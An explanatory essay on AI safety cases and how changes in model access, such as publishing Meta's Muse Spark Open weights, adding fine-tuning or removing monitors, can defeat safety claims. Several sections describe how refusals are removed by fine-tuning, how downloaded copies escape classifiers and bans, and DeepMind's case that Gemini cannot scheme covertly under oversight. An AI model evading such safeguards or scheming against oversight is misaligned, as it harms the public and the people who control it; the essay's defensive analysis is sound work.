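# When a Change in Access Should Reopen an AI Safety Case

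## What a safety case is and how it depends on access

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated operational context, the setting in which people use it. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence have written safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 researchers, governments and some AI companies have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For these models, the operational context includes access, meaning who can use the model, through which software, and with what filters and monitors. A developer can change all of these without retraining the model, and the change may invalidate an argument that previously held.

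Meta's Muse Spark is a recent example. When it launched in April 2026, people could use it on Meta's website and in the Meta AI app, and selected customers had a private preview of its API, the interface through which other software calls a model. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that Meta did not publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta judged that without safeguards the model would probably reach the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. Meta released it because it had added refusals on dangerous topics, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. With these measures in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" for deployment within Meta AI.

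On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which developers can download, customise and run on their own machines. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had received extra safety training and had passed release criteria derived from the company's scaling framework. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), relaying the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the release builds on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version than the model Meta assessed in April. The model and the access therefore changed together. We can isolate the effect of access by asking how much of the April argument would still hold if Meta had published the April weights unchanged.

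### The four components

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Meta published a preparedness report rather than a formal safety case, but the same parts are easy to find in it.

Objectives are the requirements that define "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million. Meta's objective was looser, requiring residual risk to be no higher than "moderate". In the arguments, the developer breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it is met, and explains why the evidence supports each one. Evidence is observable material such as test results, expert judgements, documented plans and reports from red teams (people hired to attack the system). The system is assumed to be unsafe,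 and the developer has to argue otherwise. The conclusion has to be about the outcome, so showing that staff ran the right tests or followed the right procedure is not enough.

A safety case differs from a frontier safety policy, which sets a developer's standing rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is one such policy. A safety case covers one system, and its author must justify the policy's thresholds as well as show that the system stays below them.

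Access enters a safety case through its scope, the range of conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" broadly, and its key elements include who can access the model and how. They want the scope to specify whether the developer will release the weights or offer only an API. They also want it to list which later changes, such as expanded access or fine-tuning after deployment (further training that adjusts a finished model), the case already covers and which require an updated case. In their worked sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to a staff member. If the developer removed that assistant, the sketch would no longer describe the deployment, even though the model would be unchanged.

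Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant that runs several agents in parallel, similarly ties its risk rating to deployment "as a chat interface within Meta AI". The rating therefore does not cover publishing the model's weights. Publishing them might still be safe, but the existing argument gives no support for thinking so.

### What access consists of

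Access is usually described as a range from closed to open. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. The last two are both often called "open source", but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes a fully open release, which includes the source code and training data, from a downloadable one, which usually includes the weights and architecture but withholds other parts. Toby Shevlane's related idea of structured access, summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), is that a developer should provide capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

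A single scale of access is too coarse for a safety case. Two models can both be at the API level even though only one accepts fine-tuning or only one can browse the web. An access regime is the full set of conditions under which people and software can reach a model, and it has at least seven dimensions. The table applies them to Meta's two releases. The April column is based on The Decoder and Meta, and the October column combines Mint's account of the release with what anyone who has the weights can do.

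| Dimension | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users and vetting | Users of Meta's app and website; selected customers in an API preview | Anyone who downloads the files; customers of outside API platforms |
| Weights | Meta keeps them | On Hugging Face and several cloud platforms |
| Fine-tuning | No outsider holds weights to retrain | Any holder can retrain the model |
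| Tools and network | A chat product, without the user-connected tools an attacker would need for multi-step plans | Whatever the operator connects |
| Filters | Meta decides what screens requests and answers | The operator decides; only the safety training travels with the weights |
| Monitoring | Meta looks for persistent misuse | Meta cannot see what a privately run copy does |
| Power to withdraw | Meta can patch the product or shut a user out | Downloaded copies keep working |

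The dimensions of access can change separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example argument in which the developer gives fine-tuning access only to identified organisations or researchers, so vetting stays strict while fine-tuning becomes available. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 but reserved a specialised variant for selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

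Weights are the exception, because publishing them settles most of the other rows too. Whoever holds a copy chooses its users, tools and filters. The power to withdraw is perhaps the easiest row to forget, since ordinary use doesn't depend on it. A developer can quickly restore a filter it has relaxed, but it cannot recall published weights. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, a commentary on Meta's earlier Llama models, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can block a new attack technique or ban a malicious customer, while Meta could do neither once people had downloaded Llama. The piece is openly hostile to Meta, but this point follows from how downloads work.

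### Inability and safeguards arguments

How much a change in access weakens a safety case depends on the kind of argument the case uses. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Evaluators test the pre-mitigation model, a version that answers every request, and try to show that it cannot do what an attacker would need. A safeguards argument is that the model is capable enough to cause the harm, but refusals, filters, monitoring or account controls limit misuse. Buhl and colleagues class such measures as "control" and list two other strategies, which are to argue that the model can be trusted not to cause harm or that other AI systems have verified this.

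They expect early safety cases to argue that a model lacks the capability to cause severe harm, and they expect that argument to become unavailable as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasoned the same way when it began its work on safety cases in 2024. It held that capability tests were sufficient because models at the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control.

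Meta used both kinds of argument in its April assessment. The chemical and biological conclusion rests on safeguards, while the cybersecurity conclusion rests mostly on the model's inability. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking exercises in a test called Cybench, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark solved none of the scenarios in a harder test, CyScenarioBench. Meta also counted refusals and misuse monitoring as additional support.

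If Meta had published the April weights, the cybersecurity argument would have mostly held, because a low score on the pre-mitigation model does not depend on the chat product around it, although fine-tuning or better tools might raise the score. The chemical and biological argument would have lost most of its support, because monitoring and deterrence would not have applied to privately run copies. Meta's finding that the pre-mitigation model was probably "high risk" would still stand, but it counts against release.

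The refusals are harder to classify, because training puts them into the weights and every downloaded copy includes them, but they are also easy to remove. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face whose guardrails had been deliberately removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had anticipated this, and before the release it fine-tuned gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, tested the result, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. That argument suits open weights better than a refusal rate does, because it does not assume that the refusals will last.

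An argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm can also stop holding when access has not changed. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, the company could no longer rule out "high risk" in cybersecurity for the model without mitigations. Muse Spark Open is built on a still later version, so a safety case for it could not simply reuse the cybersecurity argument from April.

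### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers write these arguments down in standard notations so that a reviewer can see which claim depends on what. One of the best known is Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Part of the chemical weapons argument for Muse Spark might look like this in it (the score is Meta's, the wording is a reconstruction):

- Claim: members of the public cannot get serious help with chemical weapons from the model.
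- Argument: the public can reach the model only through Meta AI, so a high refusal rate there means that harmful help is rare.
- Evidence: the deployed system scored 99.4 on a test of refusals about chemical agents.

Suppose the developer then publishes the weights. The evidence is still true, since the deployed system did earn that score and would earn it again. But it no longer supports the claim, because the argument assumed access "only through Meta AI", which is now false. In safety-case terminology, publication is a defeater, meaning a reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence.

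"Argument" here means the justification that links one claim to one piece of evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative, it means the whole hierarchy of claims, which is also how Buhl and colleagues use the word. The difference causes some confusion, but in either notation somebody has to write down the linking step. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. This omission matters for access because the missing step is often the only place where an author would have had to state who can reach the model.

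### Where the method comes from, and its critics

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Defence and aerospace adopted them later. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard 00-56, whose definition AISI adopts, requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so safety cases depended on context long before they were used for AI.

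Safety cases have long had critics. Several cited by Buhl and colleagues, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly believe that they do, which is weaker support than one would like for a method meant to prevent catastrophes.

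Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering background, accept the method but object to how AI researchers have used it. They argue that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at the moment of deployment, because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed a flight test. A case assembled at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also argue that the success of safety cases in other industries, which is the main reason for bringing them into AI, doesn't support a method that uses the same name without following the same practice.

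Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that safety cases distort how people reason and that developers would do better to focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of gathering evidence about risk, from a system's first design to its retirement. They want developers to identify hazards early, record how each control reduces them, and name a person responsible for the remaining risk.

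AISI's defence is more modest. It accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, but it still wants detailed sketches because a written argument gives critics something specific to challenge. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that explicit reasoning helps with maintenance, because it is easier to see what else is affected when a safeguard stops working. Neither reply shows that safety cases reduce accidents. But the second is a strong practical reason to have a safety case when access changes, since test results alone do not show which results depend on a filter.

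The demand for a safety case that covers a system's whole life is also particularly important here, because developers often know about a change in access well before they make it. The Decoder noted that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was already talking in April 2026 about plans to open-source future versions. According to news.at, Mistral opened its API preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and promised in the same announcement to publish the weights by the end of the month. A safety case written only for that preview would have been out of date in 23 days.

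## Finding the claims that depend on access

Only one step in the chemical weapons argument for Muse Spark mentioned access. A full safety case can contain dozens of claims, and many that depend on access do not mention it. To find them, we can check what each claim assumes about access, whether the author wrote that assumption down, and which change in access would make the claim false or unsupported. The seven dimensions of an access regime (users, weights, fine-tuning, tools, filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw) work well as a checklist.

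Two published templates are good practice material because they are detailed enough to trace and use different kinds of argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents a safeguards argument for an AI assistant with dangerous capabilities. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) presents an inability argument for a model that is too weak to give hackers much help. Both systems are imaginary, so the templates show how such arguments fit together but not how well they hold up in practice.

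### The safeguards template

The developer in this template has tested its assistant without safeguards and found that it could seriously help someone attempt a certain kind of large-scale harm, so the developer can't make an inability argument. It adds refusal training, identity checks for new accounts, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for people who report jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), and a patch every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks. A red team then tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer uses the time this takes to estimate the remaining risk.

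The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- C1: the assistant could only raise the risk above the threshold by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
- C2: if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from that pathway stays below the threshold.
- C3: the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts.

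Clymer and colleagues' first statement of C0 begins with "Given safeguards", but the version in the finished case omits those words. Someone who read only the finished case would see a claim about the assistant in general, although the argument covers only an assistant that the developer hosts and protects.

C1 rests on experts' assessment of capability tests. It concerns novices, whom the template defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The claim holds only if the tests covered everything the assistant can do once deployed. If the developer later connects it to new tools, this may open a second pathway to harm, which would make C1 false even if every safeguard worked perfectly. The template does not list the tools the evaluators used, so a real case would have to add them.

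Switching off a classifier makes C3 false, so C0 loses its support. It does not make C2 false, because C2 is conditional. Similarly, cutting a car's brake line does not disprove the statement that the car will stop if its brakes work. A reviewer who checked only C2 after such a change might therefore conclude that nothing was wrong. The claims underneath C2, however, describe what the developer tested and how, and several of them depend directly on access.

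One of these, C2.2.1.3, is that the tested safeguards are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones. "Conservative" means that any error in the test should make the system look more dangerous than it is. According to the template, jailbreak patching is the only safeguard that differs between the test and the deployment, apart from account bans, which the developer tests separately. The developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours in deployment, while in the test it patches them every 24 hours or after a red teamer has obtained three answers, whichever comes first.

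Clymer and colleagues explain that the tested safeguard is stricter than the deployed one because a red teamer who found a jailbreak that worked on every request could get through the whole prepared set, while a real novice would get a few answers and then have to stop and use them. Experts in the template judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so even under the stricter patching, the red teamer gets as many useful answers as a novice would.

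The claim therefore depends on a person reading an answer and spending the rest of the day on other work. Suppose the developer adds an agent that can use 30 answers a day. The patch still arrives only every 24 hours, so an attacker could get 30 useful answers before it takes effect, while the red team got only three. The test would now overstate how well the safeguards work, although nobody has changed them. Clymer and colleagues say the daily number must be an upper bound for the whole pathway to harm, but they do not link it to the kind of access that makes three plausible.

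C2.2.1.3 can also fail when requests reach the model by a different route. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested assistants for biology research, including two set-ups that added controls to a provider's Opus model. Both appeared to separate hazardous requests from legitimate ones. A later breakdown attributed a gain of 55.3 points to the provider's own blocking, and changes of −4.3 and 0.0 points to the added controls. The paper concludes that evaluators should test the whole access path as deployed, not a single named control. A company that credited its own filter with this result and then switched providers could lose the blocking that produced it.

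C2.2.1.4 is the claim that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. The developer hires red teamers for their skill, pays them well for breaking the safeguards, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The template also requires them to have at least as many resources as a novice attacker. An appendix specifies that red teamers can use the internet, other AI models, black markets and a cash budget, and should have "the same or greater access" to the safeguards and the underlying model.

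This is the template's clearest statement about access, and it is fairly easy to check after a change. We can list what an attacker can now do and compare it with what the red team could do during testing. If the developer has started to offer fine-tuning and the red team could only send prompts, the claim no longer holds. Smaller changes count too. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer that publicly describes its safeguards at launch without having shown the description to its red team, which would have left the red team knowing less than attackers.

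A change in access to a different model can have the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, whose providers' controls and monitoring make such flaws harder to find directly. Anyone can now experiment privately on Muse Spark Open. If it is similar enough to the model Meta hosts, attackers can practise on it in ways an earlier red team could not, unless Meta gave that team the weights. A safety case for a hosted model should therefore also state which closely related models are public.

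The next claim, C2.2.1.5, is that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Part of the evidence is that the assistant "cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously", which is an inability claim inside a safeguards case. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this as usual, because a case built on misuse safeguards still has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Network access or longer unsupervised runs can therefore invalidate a safeguards case without affecting any misuse filter.

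Finally, C2.2.2 is about how much bans delay an attacker. A separate red team looks for ways around the identity checks, and the developer adds the resulting delay to its estimates. This assumes that users need an account the developer can check and close. Guest access would undermine that assumption, and selling the model through a cloud platform that manages its own customers might too.

### Why C3 fails when the weights are public

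The evidence for C3 is the developer's commitment to its own policies and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards".

This judgement is reasonable for a hosted model. Outsiders can evade a safeguard with a prompt, but the red-team evidence under C2 already covers that. To remove a safeguard, they would have to break into the developer's systems or get help from its staff. The judgement therefore also depends on the developer's security, since a thief who copied the weights would change the access regime without the developer choosing to.

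Once the weights are public, most of the safeguards no longer apply. The classifiers, identity checks and bans run on the developer's servers, so people who download the model can avoid these safeguards by running it elsewhere. The developer can keep paying for reports of jailbreaks and can publish a corrected model, but it cannot make anyone install it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to ensure that every copy of an open-weight model receives a safety update. Refusal training comes with the download, but users can undo it with further training.

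The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, and is concerned with highly motivated malicious actors. But attackers do not need the skill if someone else has already uploaded a modified copy, as happened with gpt-oss.

C3 starts to weaken before any weights leave the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API. When the weights are public, removing it is far cheaper and can't be undone. A hosted model with a fine-tuning service still has its classifiers and account bans, so C3 may survive in part, but the judgement that no outsider can remove safeguards would need rewriting.

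The developer's commitments cannot support the claim, because the developer could keep all of them and run its own classifiers for years while other people ran copies of the model without classifiers. Its policy of correcting a dangerous deployment within a month has the same weakness. The last resort under that policy is to restrict access, which would not stop people from running copies they already have.

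Clymer and colleagues did write down the assumption that the developer hosts the model. They state in their introduction, but not next to C3, that they cover measures applied to assistant APIs and leave out arguments for open-weight models. In a real safety case, it would be safer to state beside C3 that the developer runs the only copies of the model.

### The inability template

Goemans and colleagues develop the claim (C1.1) that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. They divide cyberattacks into conventional (C2.1) and novel (C2.2), then divide the conventional attacks into specific scenarios. For example, C3.1 is the claim that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators test the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model unable to help with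 those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The template leaves the deployment context of C1.1 open. Goemans and colleagues say a real case should specify it, including whether the release is staged or global and whether people get API access or an open-source model. They expect the safety case for an open-source model, which the developer cannot recall, to need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling. If a developer copied the template without filling in this detail, the truth of C1.1 would depend on which release the reader had in mind.

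Further down, the developer turns the scenario into hacking exercises, sets pass marks for them, and chooses how to run the tests. The choice of test (C6) depends on access because people can use the same model in different ways. Goemans and colleagues want a separate evaluation of agents built around the model, because someone with technical skills could build one and it might be more capable than a person chatting with the model. If a product offered only a chat window, its developer might argue that tests with human users were enough, but that argument would fail once the developer opened an API.

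The claims that depend most on access concern elicitation. C7.1 states the model's score, and C7.x adds that the evaluators did not underestimate its ability. C8.1 rules out one reason for an underestimate, which the template calls prosaic underelicitation, where the evaluators' efforts "fall short of the reasonably foreseeable elicitation capabilities of the threat actor". (The text at one point prints C8.1 as C7.1.) Whether the evaluators did enough therefore depends on what an attacker can do with the model, and a change in access can affect that even if the score stays the same.

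Suppose the evaluators gave the model a web browser and tried many prompts, but did not fine-tune it. If attackers can only send prompts through an API, the evaluators may well have got as much out of the model as attackers could. If the developer then offers fine-tuning, attackers can try a method the evaluators never used. The recorded score is still correct, but it no longer shows what an attacker could get from the model.

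Even evaluators who did fine-tune the model might underestimate what attackers could get it to do. The template's evidence E8.3 is that evaluators trained the model on examples of successful hacking, and its defeater D8.2 is that attackers may have better examples. A nation state, for instance, might have a private database of vulnerabilities. The template assumes that a moderately resourced state can spend up to $10 million on an operation and build specialised scaffolding, while a technical non-expert can spend at most $1,000. Elicitation thorough enough to show what the non-expert could achieve may fall far short of what the state could achieve, so a case also has to specify which attackers can reach the model and in what form.

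C8.1 can become false even when the developer has changed nothing. If somebody publishes much better scaffolding, everyone with API access can use it, and an earlier evaluation may no longer be good enough. Under E8.2, evaluators keep watching leaderboards and developer communities for new techniques that improve similar models. They will miss some improvements because some people keep theirs secret (D8.1). Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative capability thresholds, so that a modest improvement in the real world does not immediately make the model dangerous.

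The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. Giving a browser to a model that scores far below a cybersecurity apprentice probably won't invalidate the case, but giving one to a model that scores just below an apprentice might.

The template's branch on novel attacks, C2.2, relies on monitoring and response plans more than on the model's inability, because nobody can test a model on forms of attack that nobody has thought of. The monitoring covers both the system and its downstream use. Unlike the branch on conventional attacks, this branch loses much of its support if the developer stops monitoring, or publishes the weights and can no longer see what people do with them.

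### When an inability argument depends on oversight

The same problem has appeared in a safety case for a real model. Google DeepMind published a case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that it lacked what was required. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on an external review of this argument, which they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

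The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. These basic facts about access could affect almost every claim in the case. The reviewers recommend that a developer describe the system and its environment, and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

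The argument itself contained a more important assumption. DeepMind reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The model's "inability" therefore depends on the people and processes around it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wanted a Gemini coding agent. They concluded that DeepMind's argument was arguably a control case, because "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They want developers to give customers an explicit list of conditions under which a safety claim holds, as suppliers of safety-critical components do in other industries, and to tie evaluation results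 to an identified configuration.

The experience suggests checking whether the conclusion of any argument labelled "inability" still follows without relying on any safeguard, including supervision by staff. The evaluation needs the same check, because a model may score badly on a hacking exercise by refusing to attempt it. That score is evidence of the model's refusals, which someone might remove, rather than of its ability.

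### The claims and the changes that defeat them

OpenAI's policy contains a similar exercise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its requirement for a Safeguards Report, which should identify the ways severe harm could occur in a given deployment and match each one to the relevant safeguards. The table below starts from the claims instead and adds the changes that would defeat them.

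| Claim | What it assumes about access | Written down? | Change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards C1: only one pathway matters | The deployed assistant can do no more than the tested one | No | New tools, or fine-tuning that opens another pathway |
| Safeguards C2.2.1.3: tested safeguards stand in for deployed ones | Requests pass through the same safeguards, and novices gain from at most three answers a day | In part | A relaxed filter, a different provider, or automated use |
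| Safeguards C2.2.1.4: the red team matches attackers | Red teamers had every kind of access that attackers have | Yes | Fine-tuning, public weights, or published details that the red team lacked |
| Safeguards C2.2.1.5: test behaviour is representative | The assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself | Yes, but without a list of tools | Network access or more autonomy |
| Safeguards C2.2.2: bans cost attackers time | Users need accounts that the developer can close | In the description of the safeguards | Guest access, outside resellers or downloads |
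| Safeguards C3: safeguards stay in place | The developer runs the only copies | Only in the paper's scope | Public or stolen weights, or a filter that the developer switches off |
| Inability C1.1: no unacceptable cyber risk | A particular kind of release | Left for the developer to specify | A wider or more open release |
| Inability C2.2: novel attacks are manageable | The developer can see how people use the model | Yes | An end to monitoring, or downloads |
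| Inability C6: the right kinds of test | The tests cover every way of using the model | In general terms | A move from chat to an API |
| Inability C7.x and C8.1: no underestimate | Evaluators had tools and fine-tuning as good as the attackers' | Yes, through the definitions | A fine-tuning service, public weights or better scaffolding |

If the developer removes its filters, the safeguards case fails at C2.2.1.3 and C3, but the main branch of the inability case is unaffected as long as the evaluators tested the pre-mitigation model. Better tools and fine-tuning threaten both cases because they can make the model more capable than it was in the test. The safeguards case is therefore exposed to nearly every kind of change, while the inability case is mainly exposed to changes that help attackers elicit more capability from the model.

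Draft US government guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists warns that fine-tuning through an API can significantly limit a developer's options for preventing jailbreaks. It also warns that sharing a model's weights can limit the developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

If the model can cause the harm, an inability argument is false, and the developer has to rely on safeguards, even though that means keeping track of many more assumptions.

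### Which evidence carries over to a new regime

A developer that changes access often doesn't have to repeat every test. A useful rule is that evidence from a more permissive regime supports a claim about a stricter one, but not the reverse. Neither template states this as a general rule. The closest is Clymer and colleagues' requirement that red teamers have at least as much access as attackers, which rests on the same logic.

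Regime A is at least as permissive as regime B if an attacker can do everything under A that they can do under B. The maximum harm under B then cannot exceed the maximum harm under A, so if the worst outcome under A is acceptable, the worst outcome under B is too. The reverse does not follow, because actions that are possible only under A may cause more harm.

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, for example, would also support offering the same weights through a filtered API, but the refusal score from Meta's deployed chat product would not support publishing the weights. Evidence of danger carries over from restricted access to open access. If a red team can obtain harmful answers with the filters on, attackers can obtain them with the filters off.

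However, a test shows only what the testers managed to do, which may be well below the true maximum. Evaluators who had permission to fine-tune a model but made one short attempt have shown little about fine-tuning, so the rule is useful only if C7.x holds.

The number of users also matters. Clymer and colleagues note that safeguards can become less effective after launch because many more people are looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. A month without problems among 1,000 preview customers is therefore weak evidence that a global release will be safe, even if the software is identical.

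C2.2.1.3 appears to be an exception to the rule, since a test with stricter patching supports a deployment with looser patching. This inference depends on the additional claim that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. Other exceptions are possible, but each needs a similar argument about the specific difference, and the author should include that argument in the case.

The rule also covers only what attackers can do. Some people defend open weights by arguing that they help society protect itself, an argument Clymer and colleagues leave aside. A developer that relies on this benefit cannot assume it will remain under stricter access, because defenders would lose access too.

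Some access regimes cannot be ranked. For example, a developer might offer the public a chat assistant without tools, then give 50 vetted security companies a version that can run code and use the internet. The new regime has more tools but fewer users, so neither regime contains the other. Red-team results from the public assistant do not cover the tools, and results from the 50 companies would not show what anonymous members of the public might do.

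In such cases we can apply the rule to one claim at a time. The evidence on account bans may still apply, since a vetted company is harder to impersonate than an ordinary user. The claims about autonomous harm and elicitation need new tests with the tools connected. Alternatively, the developer could test a combined regime, in which anyone can use all the tools. A good result would support both real regimes, but a bad result would not show that either is unsafe, because the danger might come only from combining open access with the tools.

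RobotCorp's situation was also of this kind. It planned to let only its product developers use the coding agent, which is much narrower than use across Google, but it did not have Google's oversight. It also wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, whereas the reviewers had taken DeepMind's "severe harm" to start at about $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues could not make the inherited argument fit RobotCorp's case, so they designed new controls for the agent and changed the decision under review to whether RobotCorp should invest in those controls and gather evidence about them before considering deployment.

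## Writing access assumptions as triggers for review

A safety case can go out of date unnoticed even if its author has found every claim that depends on access and written down each assumption. For example, the product manager who opens the model to a new group of users may never have read the case. A trigger is meant to prevent this by naming in advance a change that obliges the developer to review the case. It needs four parts: a fact that someone can observe, a limit on that fact, a person who watches it, and a consequence if it crosses the limit.

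The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes free accounts and an AI assistant that flags suspected violations to staff. A trigger for the monitoring assumption could track the share of conversations the assistant covers and the time staff take to deal with a flag. This would be better than tracking whether the assistant is running, because it could run perfectly while nobody reads its flags. The limits might be at least 99% of conversations and at most 24 hours. The head of the monitoring team could check both figures every week, and a breach could oblige the company to start a review within five working days.

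The assumption about accounts needs less work because it is already permissive. Almost anyone can open a free account, so a new paid tier or a launch in another country would not make it false. It would become false if the developer let people use the system without an account or gave them the weights. In general, a safety case with a broad scope needs fewer triggers but a stronger argument. Buhl and colleagues expect that more capable systems may need narrower safety cases, perhaps one for each application, and those will need more triggers.

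### Buffers

Buhl and colleagues also give their imaginary system two buffers, which are margins of future capability gain that the case already allows for. One covers a year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting. The other covers further training, up to 10% of the compute (the amount of calculation) used in pre-training. Once the system passes these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

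The scaffolding buffer allows for the better techniques that outsiders keep finding for an unchanged model. Its size depends on a forecast of how much these techniques will add to the model's capabilities, which the sketch supports with evidence that includes a trend analysis. The year is therefore best read as an amount of improvement, and the developer should track that improvement as well as the time elapsed. If new agent software produces the whole forecast gain in five months, a developer who waits until the end of the year will start the new case seven months late.

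This buffer does not cover changes that the forecast left out. A forecast of how much people will improve their prompts gives little information about what the model could do with a fine-tuning service or a connection to a company's internal network, and none about who the users are or whether anyone is monitoring them.

The training buffer is easier to check, because the developer's records show how much compute a training run used. The model in the sketch has 1 trillion parameters and took 10^26 operations to pre-train, so the limit is 10^25. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the limit allows further training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A developer that substantially retrains a model and keeps using the old case would exceed the limit, but nearly all ordinary fine-tuning would stay below it. A customer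 who trained the same model on 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the pre-training compute, and that much training can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

Both buffers measure how far the model is from a dangerous capability, so they suit an inability argument like the one in the sketch. If the model already has that capability and the developer relies on safeguards, the margin has to be in the safeguards instead, for example in a filter that works better than the argument requires.

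### What AISI asks for after deployment

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) proposes five steps for developers that rely on safeguards against misuse. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, ideally including the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes. It then describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, and sets out a plan for regular reassessment. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

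The last step makes reassessment part of the justification for deploying the model. Under these principles, a developer has to justify that its safeguards will continue to meet the requirements over time, so excellent red-team results are not enough without a plan for repeating the tests. AISI gives a new jailbreak as an example of what can go wrong. The principles also distinguish "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective, from safeguards that block harmful behaviour or keep attackers out altogether. A trigger is arguably a maintenance safeguard, and the developer should be able to show that it works. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, includes a template of questions for developers.

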